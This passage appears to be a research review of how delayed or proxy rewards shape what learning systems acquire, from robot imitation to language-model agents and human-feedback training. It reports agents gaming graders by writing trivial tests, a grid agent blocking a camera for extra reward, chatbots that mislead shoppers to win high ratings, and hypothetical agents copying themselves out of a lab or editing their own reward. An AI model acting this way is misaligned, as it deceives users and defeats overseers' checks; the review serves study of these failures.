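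How much help the learner needs depends on the task. If the network can represent the expert exactly, more demonstrations are enough. If it cannot, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, the learner needs the expert to label those states. Spencer and colleagues think that many real problems fall in a "Goldilocks" regime between these extremes, where the expert visits every state the learner will reach, though perhaps rarely. In that regime, a simulator can show how often the learner reaches each state, and training can weight the demonstrations to match. For example, if a car that follows the light has a pedestrian ahead and the light off in 30 of 300 frames, and the expert has only one such frame, counting the expert's frame thirty times would penalize ignoring the pedestrian much more heavily.

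Plain cloning also did well on standard tasks. Trained on 25 demonstrations, it scored 5,349 on the walking robot Walker2d, compared with the expert's 5,496, and 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554.

Both sides agree that the network relies on a feature that predicts actions well but later misleads it. Their disagreement matters when the expert saw something that is missing from the learner's observations. If the driver braked for a pedestrian outside the camera's view, the brake light is real evidence of the pedestrian, and more recordings will not make the network ignore it. Spencer and colleagues accept this. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single decision, and so no feedback, in which hidden confounders change when the policy is in use. Methods that correct only for covariate shift make no difference there, because the error is in the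 learned link between observation and action. The problem is hardly visible during training, when the confounded policies score 0.721 and 0.688 and the expert scores 0.750.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat the earlier problems as special cases of one framework. They separate hidden factors that the expert sees from noise that nobody sees. In their example, airline staff set profit margins with seasonal demand in mind, but fluctuating operating costs, which the staff do not know, also affect the final prices. If such noise lasts fewer than *k* steps, older history is independent of the noise now affecting the action. They therefore look for a policy π that satisfies

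E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where aₜ is the recorded action and hₜ is the history up to step *t*. The policy's errors must average zero given only what happened at least *k* steps ago. Timing limits this method, because the longer the noise lasts, the older the usable history must be and the less it reveals about the present.

Lee's drone results count against the view that better coverage is enough. With DAgger, a planner that knew the whole map labelled the states the drone reached and took over when a crash was likely. The first round raised success from 0 to 21.1 per cent, but success fell to 12.8 per cent after a second round. Four variants aimed at the shortcut gave between 11.1 and 15.6 per cent. On expert frames, the policies still copied their last command. Lee trained each version once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

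### Robot policies that predict many actions at once

Many recent robot policies use diffusion, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly each action depends on the one before. They trained a small network to predict actions from the previous action alone, then divided its error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 indicates copying. Older policies, which predict one best action, scored above 1 on three simulated tasks. Diffusion policies scored far below 1, and their actions depended on past actions 10 to 100 times less strongly than the expert's did.

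Part of that gap may come from the randomness in how diffusion policies choose actions, which would make their actions less predictable even if they used the history well. But the success of past-token prediction suggests that they were also neglecting useful history. This method requires the policy to reproduce its past actions as well as predict future ones, which is nearly the reverse of the adversary Wen and colleagues used. It brought the dependence close to the expert's and roughly tripled the success rate of policies with long histories. When the robot is running, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches the robot's actual actions.

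Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, varied how far into the future a policy has to predict. In one task, a simulated robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions change every episode, so it has to remember how many it has pressed. The researchers trained policies to predict either 10 or 50 actions at a time, then tested how well a simple classifier could read the number of presses from each policy's internal features. The classifier did well on the expert's recordings with both kinds of policy. Compared with the recordings, its error on the policies' own attempts was 7.2 times as large for policies that predicted 10 actions and 2.9 times as large for those that predicted 50.

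Policies trained to predict 50 actions at a time also succeeded much more often, even when they carried out only 10 before predicting again, so the benefit came from training and not from committing to a longer plan. For policies that received the true state directly, the number of actions predicted made little difference.

The braking example suggests why a longer horizon helps. Copying the light predicts the next action correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, the tenth action ahead 93 per cent, and the fiftieth 80 per cent, which is worse than never braking. A pedestrian halfway across the road is a better guide than the light to how long the car will have to wait. Among these imitation studies, this experiment comes closest to changing a time interval and measuring what a network learns, although it measured what the features contain, not how much the network relies on a particular proxy.

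### Histories that the demonstrations do not cover

Mark and colleagues then trained the image-processing part of the network to report the true number of presses, which is what the policy needs to remember. Accuracy rose on unseen expert recordings but fell from 86 to 18 per cent on the policy's own attempts, and the success rate fell from 56 to 19 per cent. One possible reason is that the expert works at a steady pace, so elapsed time is a good guide to the number of presses until the robot fumbles and falls behind. If so, the network learned to rely on elapsed time despite being trained with the correct label, because the recordings contained too few cases in which elapsed time gave the wrong count.

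They conclude that the bottleneck is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and expert demonstrations include few mistakes and recoveries. Their method, Big Picture Policies, shortens the history instead of collecting more data. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, picks out the moments that matter, such as a button press or the opening of a drawer. The policy receives only those frames and the current one, so its input is much the same after a clumsy attempt as after a smooth one. The table gives success rates on a real two-armed robot.

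| Task | Current image only | Regularly sampled history | Past-token prediction | Big Picture Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Serve two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Replace a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Take apart and rebuild a stack | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

In the marshmallow task, policies with the ordinary history sometimes made the motion of dropping a marshmallow when the gripper was empty. Past-token prediction helped where past movements reveal the state of the task. It did not help with the drawers, where the arm pulls back the same way from an empty drawer as from a failed grasp.

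If coverage is the problem, enough demonstrations should fix it, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. On the mug task, extra demonstrations at first made the ordinary history policy worse, but with enough of them it matched Big Picture Policies. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a toy task in which an agent sees its goal once, at a random moment, and must be at the goal when the episode ends. Policies that received the full history succeeded less often as episodes grew longer, and their success seemed to level off even as the number of demonstrations increased.

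Access to its history can also mislead a policy. *MOON* (2026) tested four policies that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. Each policy ran twice from the same position, once with its visual history and once with only the current image. Clearing the history raised the success rate from 13.7 to 28.6 per cent when the robot had just strayed more than 2 metres from its route, but lowered it from 76.0 to 48.3 per cent when the robot was on its route.

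A robot that has just gone off course nearly always needs to turn. After a forward step, an ideal navigator continued without turning in 2 per cent of these positions. The policies did so in 48 per cent with their history and in 11 per cent without it. Ten or more steps after the robot strayed, keeping the history lowered the success rate by 13.2 percentage points. Replacing it with a history from another scene lowered the rate by 12.5 points, and replacing it with noise of the same length lowered it by 7.7. A history from another scene may still show a robot moving forward, so copying could explain its effect, but not the effect of noise. *MOON* suggests that the policies had learned to treat a long history as a sign that nothing had gone wrong, because in expert demonstrations nothing ever had.

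### When the proxy is part of the label

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut that they say no amount of data can remove. A large robot model stays fixed, and a human operator takes over when it goes wrong. A small network, the residual head, learns a correction to add to the model's action. Its training label is the operator's action minus the model's action. Giving the head the model's action as an input seems natural, since that is the action it corrects.

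Suppose the model would move the gripper 3 centimetres and the operator moves it 5. The label is 2. The head can produce this by learning the operator's full movement, 5, and subtracting the 3 that it receives as input. Guo and colleagues prove that, with this input, learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. If a is the model's action, h the operator's and Δ the correction, the error is

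Δ − (h − a) = (a + Δ) − h

The right-hand side is the error of an ordinary cloned policy whose output is a + Δ. Since the head already has a, it can subtract a from any cloned policy's output to get a correction with exactly the same error. The large model's skill then contributes nothing, and a small network has to learn the whole task from a few takeovers.

In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the fixed model succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding a head that received the model's action lowered the success rate to 40 per cent. A head that received the images, the robot's state and only the size of the model's intended movement raised it to 95 per cent.

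More takeovers would not change the equivalence, but they would improve the cloned policy, so the damage is greater when the head has less data. Leaving the model's action out of the head's input is not a complete safeguard either. The model computes its action from images, the robot's state and an instruction, so a large enough head could learn to reconstruct that action and cancel it as before. This remedy makes the model's action harder to extract, much as masking the dashboard does for the brake light. The problem does not involve a delay, since the head receives the model's action at the same moment as the images.

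## Language-model agents: reward at the end or at each decision

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the model works as an agent, some of those tokens call a tool, such as a web search or a Python interpreter, and the model reads the tool's output before continuing. Developers often train such agents with an outcome reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The decision to search may come thousands of tokens before that reward, with many other decisions in between.

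### Sharing one reward over a whole answer

A common way to handle this delay is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer then gets that answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in similar contexts, and a negative one makes it less likely. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) studies models that use tools to solve mathematics problems. It starts from the same rule, with an automatic checker giving each answer one reward.

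Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question four times, and a web search cannot help with it.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, ignores the results, gets it right | 1 | +1 |
| Doesn't search, gets it right | 1 | +1 |
| Doesn't search, gets it wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Doesn't search, gets it wrong | 0 | −1 |

The useless search gets an advantage of +1, the same as the line of working that produced the answer. Two of the three answers without a search get −1, so training on this group makes searching more likely. The effect is larger on hard questions. If the model had answered eight times and only the answer with the search was right, every token in that answer would get +2.65. GRPO gives higher advantages when the rewards in a group vary less, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the algorithm's biases.

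GRPO, like Monte Carlo learning without a discount, gives early and late steps in an answer equal credit. A search 3,000 tokens before the end gets as much credit as the last word. The drawback is that useful and useless steps in the same answer also get equal credit.

Over many groups, the advantages assigned to a useless search average out to zero, like the credit for an irrelevant left turn in the key-and-door task. So if the agent has picked up a habit of searching from other questions, an outcome reward does not discourage that habit where searching neither helps nor hurts.

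*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step of the reasoning. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, so a bad step no longer lowers the credit of the good steps after it. With a small model, this version did better than the outcome version on two mathematics benchmarks. The comparison measured only accuracy, and the step scores came from a second model trained to judge reasoning.

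### Cues that set off a search

*Spurious Tool Use* tested whether outcome rewards teach an agent to choose tools based on irrelevant cues. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, which suit a web search, and half were mathematics problems, which suit a Python interpreter. In each training run, they added one irrelevant cue to every question of one type and none of the other.

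Three of the cues suggested searching: a label resembling a web index entry, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others, such as the header of a notebook cell, suggested programming. After training, the researchers gave the agent each test question twice, once with the cue and once without. The table shows how often agents trained on factual questions with a search cue searched the web when solving mathematics problems. GSM8K is a set of school-level problems that the training did not include.

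| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index label on GSM8K. Accuracy in that test fell only slightly, from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy on GSM8K more, from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent. Before training, the model almost never searched on these problems, with or without a cue.

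The arithmetic example does not fully explain this result. The agents never saw a mathematics problem with a search cue during training, so GRPO cannot have reinforced useless searches on such problems. It reinforced searches on factual questions, where they helped. Those questions all included the cue, so the agents could learn to search in response to the question, the cue, or both. The same ambiguity arose with the valve and the light when training covered only step 9. The cue was also visible from the start, along with the question, so it was not a proxy that appeared between the cause and the reward.

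### Only the tool that the agent learned to use

The programming cues had no comparable effect. Agents trained on mathematics problems with one of these cues used Python on factual questions at most 5.2 points more often when the cue was present. Agents trained without any cue showed increases of up to 5.3 points in the same test.

*Spurious Tool Use* attributes the difference to what the agents had learned. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45 and 50 per cent. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of the cues' meaning, the researchers swapped the cues between the two tasks. Search cues on mathematics problems still produced no unneeded use of Python, and programming cues on factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points. The paper concludes that an agent has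 to learn a task before it can associate a cue with that task's tool, and that the association is much stronger when the cue's meaning matches the tool.

"Competence" may be the wrong word for the first condition. The untrained model already solved about 58 per cent of the DeepMath test problems, but training did not improve its performance. An update can attach a cue to a tool only if it changes how the agent uses the tool, and training that leaves performance flat may change little. The evidence also comes from only one tool that the agent learned to use and one that it did not, with a single run for each cue, so some other difference between searching and programming could explain the result.

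The researchers also varied the share of questions with the answer-tag instruction that were factual. When all of them were factual, the instruction raised unneeded searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was 12.1 points at 90 per cent and 11.7 points at 80 per cent. There was no increase at 70 per cent, and at 60 and 50 per cent it was about 2 points or less. The agents in these runs got an outcome reward throughout, so reward at the end was enough to avoid this shortcut, provided that about three in ten of the questions with the instruction were mathematics problems.

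### A penalty for each unneeded call

As a remedy, the researchers used a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge every tool call. It was given the question, the tool and the agent's input, and judged whether a competent model could have answered without that tool. Each call judged unnecessary carried a penalty of 0.5. With this penalty, agents searched on at most 0.3 per cent of the mathematics problems, whether or not the cue was present, and their accuracy on those problems did not fall.

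The penalty also reduced searches on problems without a cue, where the search rate had been as high as 2.7 per cent. *Spurious Tool Use* gives results for the penalised agents only on mathematics, where searching was never useful. The agents may have learned to judge when a search is necessary or become reluctant to search at all. The judge could have encouraged such reluctance by penalising searches for well-known facts. Search rates and accuracy on factual questions would show which happened.

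This comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the judge adds information that the outcome reward does not contain. The experiment that Chen and colleagues ran alongside their screening theorem does not isolate it either.

It is also unclear whether the timing changed. The paper calls the penalty a dense reward, but its formula adds all the penalties and the outcome reward into one total for the episode. If GRPO treats that total in the usual way, the penalty reaches every token in the answer at the same time as the reward for being right. In the arithmetic example, the answer with the useless search would earn 0.5 instead of 1. Its tokens, including the search call, would still get an advantage of +0.30, while the correct answer without a search would get +1.51. The penalty would work by making answers with useless searches score lower on average than competing answers, rather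 than by correcting the call when the agent made it.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training two groups of agents with the same judge. In one group, the algorithm would add up the penalties and spread the total over the whole answer. In the other, it would apply each penalty only to the tokens of the call that incurred it. If both groups stopped making unneeded searches equally quickly, the judge's knowledge would explain the improvement, not the timing of the penalties.

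### MONA: keeping later rewards from reaching earlier steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, came closer to isolating the effect of timing, because they kept the rewards the same and changed how many earlier actions each reward could reinforce. They studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designer does not want. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that achieve nothing on their own, such as weakening a test and then exploiting the weakness.

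The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA train the agent to maximise different quantities:

ordinary: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful a step will be later, given before anyone has seen the consequences. An agent trained this way can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee. Leaving out the later rewards amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, so MONA changes the agent's objective.

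In the main experiment, the agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the task they covered. The code's grade depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the code's grade also reinforced the way the agent had written the tests. Under MONA, the grades were the same, but each affected only its own step.

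The ordinary agents learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all expected the same output. Their measured rewards were high, but their code did badly on thorough tests that the experimenters had withheld. The MONA agents received less measured reward but wrote better code. Both kinds of agent tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior. The results held over ten runs of each method. A second two-step task, about simulated loan decisions, showed a similar difference. To leave room for improvement in the programming task, the experimenters had told the model that it was a bad programmer, which may have influenced the strategies it tried.

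Ordinary training assigned credit correctly in this task. The agent learned that easy tests raise the code's grade, which is true, but the grade measured the wrong thing. MONA therefore stops an agent from learning a real causal chain that leads to an unwanted result. The agents in the search study, by contrast, acted on a cue unrelated to whether a search would help.

### Changing the horizon in small steps

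In the third task, Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon gradually. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, which earns a reward of 1. A camera detects the box going in, and the episode ends. The agent can instead block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, for a reward of 2. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, so even 50 extra steps would cancel only half of the gain from the second box.

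With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it did the task well without blocking the camera over a range of horizons. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for agents with neural networks, using the original team's published data. Ordinary agents' episodes ended in hacking 91.5 per cent of the time and in the intended behaviour 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, 0.0 per cent of episodes ended in hacking and 99.9 per cent in the intended behaviour.

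This is one of the clearest demonstrations from experiments with artificial agents that the reach of a reward can determine which strategy an agent adopts. It does not show which features the agent relied on, and the delay before the reward was not the variable tested.

### What the approval must leave out

The source of the approval matters as much as the horizon. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried a seemingly more objective approval signal. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each first step and used the resulting score as the approval. Hacking returned because the agent learned to write first steps that steered the frozen copy towards a high score. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer rather than on how it turns out. If the overseer played out every episode in the real environment and passed back the final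 reward, MONA would be equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. One classifier estimated how likely a step was to belong to intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to hacking, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval. The best agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has few chances to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

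MONA also has drawbacks when it works. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained with it would probably never find a strategy like move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder until they saw its results. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, an agent can still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected output. It also still has a reason to influence the overseer's opinion of its current step, though it no longer has a reason to act now to influence later opinions. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for agents whose plans people cannot evaluate, and do not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

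### Do agents come to aim at reward?

An agent that writes trivial tests may have learned a habit that happened to be rewarded, or it may be choosing whatever it expects to score well. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting the second. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

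Turner's argument starts from the point that a reward changes the learner's network. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later discover that the button triggers these updates, but it still has no reason to press it, because training has never strengthened a decision aimed at getting the button pressed.

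The essay also answers the objection that training selects agents for high reward. Such training equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, agents that seek red objects do just as well as agents that seek reward. Turner has since narrowed the essay's claims. The original version said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but Turner wrote in a November 2022 correction that this is not true in general, and that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. A later note restricts the essay to methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly, a family that includes GRPO.

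Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, disagreed in a reply to the essay. He argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, selects for policies that earn a lot of reward. Once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than trying to do the task, because the reward is rarely a perfect measure of the task. Christiano therefore expects training to favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Turner answered that selection does not guarantee this result, since evolution selected people for genetic fitness but people do not generally set out to maximise it.

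In a separate discussion of agents that never stop learning, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that might work like brains, argues that continued learning usually corrects mistaken goals. An agent that has generalised to the wrong goal will act on it in a new situation and get a disappointing reward, and the next update will correct the agent's estimate. Byrnes makes two important exceptions, for actions that nobody can undo and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. In *Reward Function Design*, he explains that a planning agent chooses by its learned value function and receives the reward only after it has carried out the plan. If the plan was to copy itself out of the laboratory or to edit its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

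### What the three views predict when reward comes late

Each of these arguments has implications for delay, though none is specifically about it. On Turner's view, a long wait lets more events accompany every reward, so more possible goals fit the agent's training equally well. The agent's eventual goal would depend on what its network was already processing when it acted. On Christiano's view, delay may slow learning, but rewarding the result of a long task leaves more room for policies that raise the score without doing the task. Byrnes's argument implies that delayed feedback postpones correction. If a reward arrives a thousand steps after a mistake, the agent can make a thousand more decisions from the same faulty estimate before it learns from that mistake.

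*Spurious Tool Use* fits Turner's account well. Searching on a mathematics problem did not increase the agents' reward, so wanting reward does not explain why the cue made them search. The result is also compatible with Christiano's argument, because searching did not reduce their reward either, and 30 training steps give selection little time to act. The runs with a weaker correlation are consistent with Byrnes's point that experience of the exceptions removes a mistake. But those agents met the exceptions from the beginning, so the runs do not show that later experience can correct a habit that has already formed.

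The MONA experiments are the best support here for Christiano's argument. Once the grade for the code could reinforce the choice of tests, training produced a policy that earned more reward but did the task worse. But an agent with a fixed habit of writing trivial tests would have behaved the same way as one aiming for a high grade. To distinguish them, an experimenter could tell the trained agents that the grader now rewards thorough tests. An agent aiming for the grade should then write more thorough tests, while one with a habit should keep writing trivial ones.

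*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* provides evidence for Turner's position. The experimenters reinforced only honest solutions, yet the model became more likely to cheat afterwards. The reasoning before those solutions discussed cheating more than usual, and training reinforced it along with the solutions, as expected from a rule like GRPO's, which credits every token of a successful answer. The result is weaker evidence against Christiano's position than it may seem, because the experimenters had removed every dishonest solution from the training data. Cheating therefore never lowered the model's reward, and training had no opportunity to select against it.

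One part of Turner's argument is also weaker for language models. The robot in the example has no concept of reward when its training begins, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward, graders and tests before its first reinforcement update. Thoughts about what will score well may therefore precede rewards from the start, and training can strengthen them like any others. Turner acknowledged in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed this case, and has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more plausible than he had argued there.

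## Human ratings given before or after the consequences

When answers can't be checked automatically, developers often rely on people to judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People usually compare the answers before anyone has acted on them. The risks of such early ratings became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered its users.

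Much advice has no value until someone uses it. A customer who asks a chatbot which television to buy may rate the conversation as soon as it ends, days before the television arrives. The customer can then judge whether the answers were clear, but can only guess how the purchase will turn out. Most of what they know about the televisions came from the chatbot, which can therefore earn a higher rating either by helping them choose a better television or by making them expect more from a bad one.

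When a customer gives a rating before the outcome, the feedback delay is negative. The rating directly rewards the customer's expectation, which is a proxy for the outcome. Even a learner with perfect credit assignment would learn to raise that expectation.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines two quantities that a rating might measure. Both are based on EU(s, z), the total discounted benefit a person can expect after the conversation. The variable s is the state of the world when the conversation ends, including the real features of each television, and z is the person's state of mind, which determines what the person does next.

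foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

In the first line, b represents the person's beliefs about the world. In the second, P represents the predictions of a world model, a system that simulates what happens next, and w is the information given to it. The chatbot's words can change z, and so change the beliefs that determine the foresight value. If the world model does not receive the conversation as input, the chatbot's words can change the hindsight value only by changing what the person does.

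Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. Buying the cheapest suitable product is worth 1, buying nothing is worth 0 and buying an unsuitable product is worth −1. If a false claim leaves the customer 90 per cent sure that the cheapest television is suitable, the customer buys it. The purchase has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 beforehand (the foresight value) but turns out to be worth −1 (the hindsight value). After an honest answer the customer buys nothing, and both values are 0. Training on foresight values therefore favours the false claim over the honest answer, and training on hindsight values does the reverse.

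Liang and colleagues also proved that when a rater sees the first N steps of the consequences, the remaining error is at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With a discount γ of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit falls from 19 with no wait to 0.11 after 100 steps. The proof assumes that the rater correctly judges whatever has already happened.

### Chatbots trained on each kind of rating

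To compare the two, Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, a customer with one absolute requirement chose one of three options or none. The chatbot had a full table of the options' features, while the customer had to ask about them. If the chosen option met the requirement, its true utility was the price of the cheapest option that met it divided by the price paid. As in the television example, choosing nothing scored 0 and choosing an option that failed the requirement scored −1.

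A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. It compared pairs of conversations and chose the one with better service, producing 11,000 comparisons for each task. Depending on the condition, it made the comparison either straight after the conversations or after learning whether the customer's choice had met the requirement. The table gives results for the shopping task with Llama-2-7B as the chatbot. Both measures range from −1 to 1. DPO trains directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

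| Training method | Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. Yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course tasks.

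The effects extended beyond the training task. The question-answering part of a test called HaluEval measures how often a model correctly judges whether an answer is made up. Llama-3-8B scored 57 per cent before training, 50 per cent after training on immediate ratings in the shopping task, and 58 per cent after training on later ratings. A habit of confirming whatever feature the customer asked about would also have earned high ratings, so these scores do not show that the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had acquired the goal of pleasing customers.

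### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each went through one shopping scenario. Participants could ask about the feature they needed and about the price, and received answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

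| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Liang and colleagues found that higher immediate ratings were correlated with higher true utility among users of the second chatbot, but found no significant correlation among users of the first.

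The study did not include the chatbot before either kind of training, so these figures alone don't establish whether immediate ratings made it worse or later ratings made it better. In the simulations, true utility fell as training on immediate ratings continued, which suggests that those ratings did harm.

Both chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger model might mislead customers less often or more skilfully. The training also depended on how closely the simulated customer matched real ones. To check this, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority's every time. But a model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6 per cent of the time. A majority vote also hides disagreement between individuals.

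The outcomes were also simulated, which was unusually easy because a product either had the required feature or lacked it. Replacing the large world model with the chatbot's own small model lowered true utility under PPO only from 0.18 to 0.12. Predicting the results of medical or career advice would be much harder.

### Later, or better informed?

The abstract of an earlier workshop version of *RLHS* attributes the benefit of hindsight to "simply delaying human feedback", but the experiments changed what raters knew as well as when they gave their ratings. A typical participant finished the whole human study in about five minutes, so the later rating came only minutes after the first. New information is a much more likely reason for the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 than the passage of time.

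An experimenter could separate the effect of waiting from the effect of having more information by adding two conditions. Some raters would wait but learn nothing new, and others would rate immediately while seeing the full product table. In the shopping task, the second group should do about as well as raters who learn the outcome, since the television's resolution is already fixed during the conversation. For advice about a career or an investment, the facts that matter most may not exist yet, and waiting may be the only way to get them.

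In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied real consequences with a browser extension that asked people to rate their conversations with language models, then asked again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight participants had 182 recorded conversations and gave 71 follow-up ratings. Trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), mostly downwards. Participants attributed the changes to checking outcomes and revisiting their options, not to time alone. This agrees with the explanation based on information, but the evidence is weak because it is one such result among six rated qualities and comes from only eight people.

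Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. But the share was well below average where users appeared to have acted on the model's output, or adopted its value judgements, against their own values. The classification method partly explains this contrast, because the classifier often put conversations in the second group when users expressed regret.

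Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave an above-average share of thumbs up. In the examples Sharma and colleagues describe, most of these users kept their false beliefs even after acting on them and suffering losses. A later rating can correct a false expectation only if the person discovers that it was false. The first impression may also influence the later rating, since people can give early feedback too much weight.

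### Approving of a means

Accurate expectations can also produce a misleading reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second, but her choice is the same in both.

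A common method of reward learning asks people to choose between two short clips of an agent's behaviour. It assumes that they choose according to the rewards within each clip:

assumed score = sum of rewards in the clip

Marklund and colleagues argue that people also consider where the clip leaves the agent:

actual score = sum of rewards in the clip + value of the final state

In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) illustrates the difference with a robot on a grid that earns a reward only in one corner. If the robot doesn't reach the corner in either clip, both have an assumed score of zero, so the method predicts that people will have no preference. Real people would prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer. To fit their choices, the method has to assign reward to the squares near the corner.

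In the simplest case, both clips show a single step from the same starting state, so the reward for that state cancels out and the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states that follow. Marklund and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the workshop, a person might prefer a half-full tank to an empty one because it will soon be full. The method would then reward the agent for a half-full tank, and if filling the tank ended the episode, the agent might collect more reward by never filling it.

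### How a small error becomes a large one

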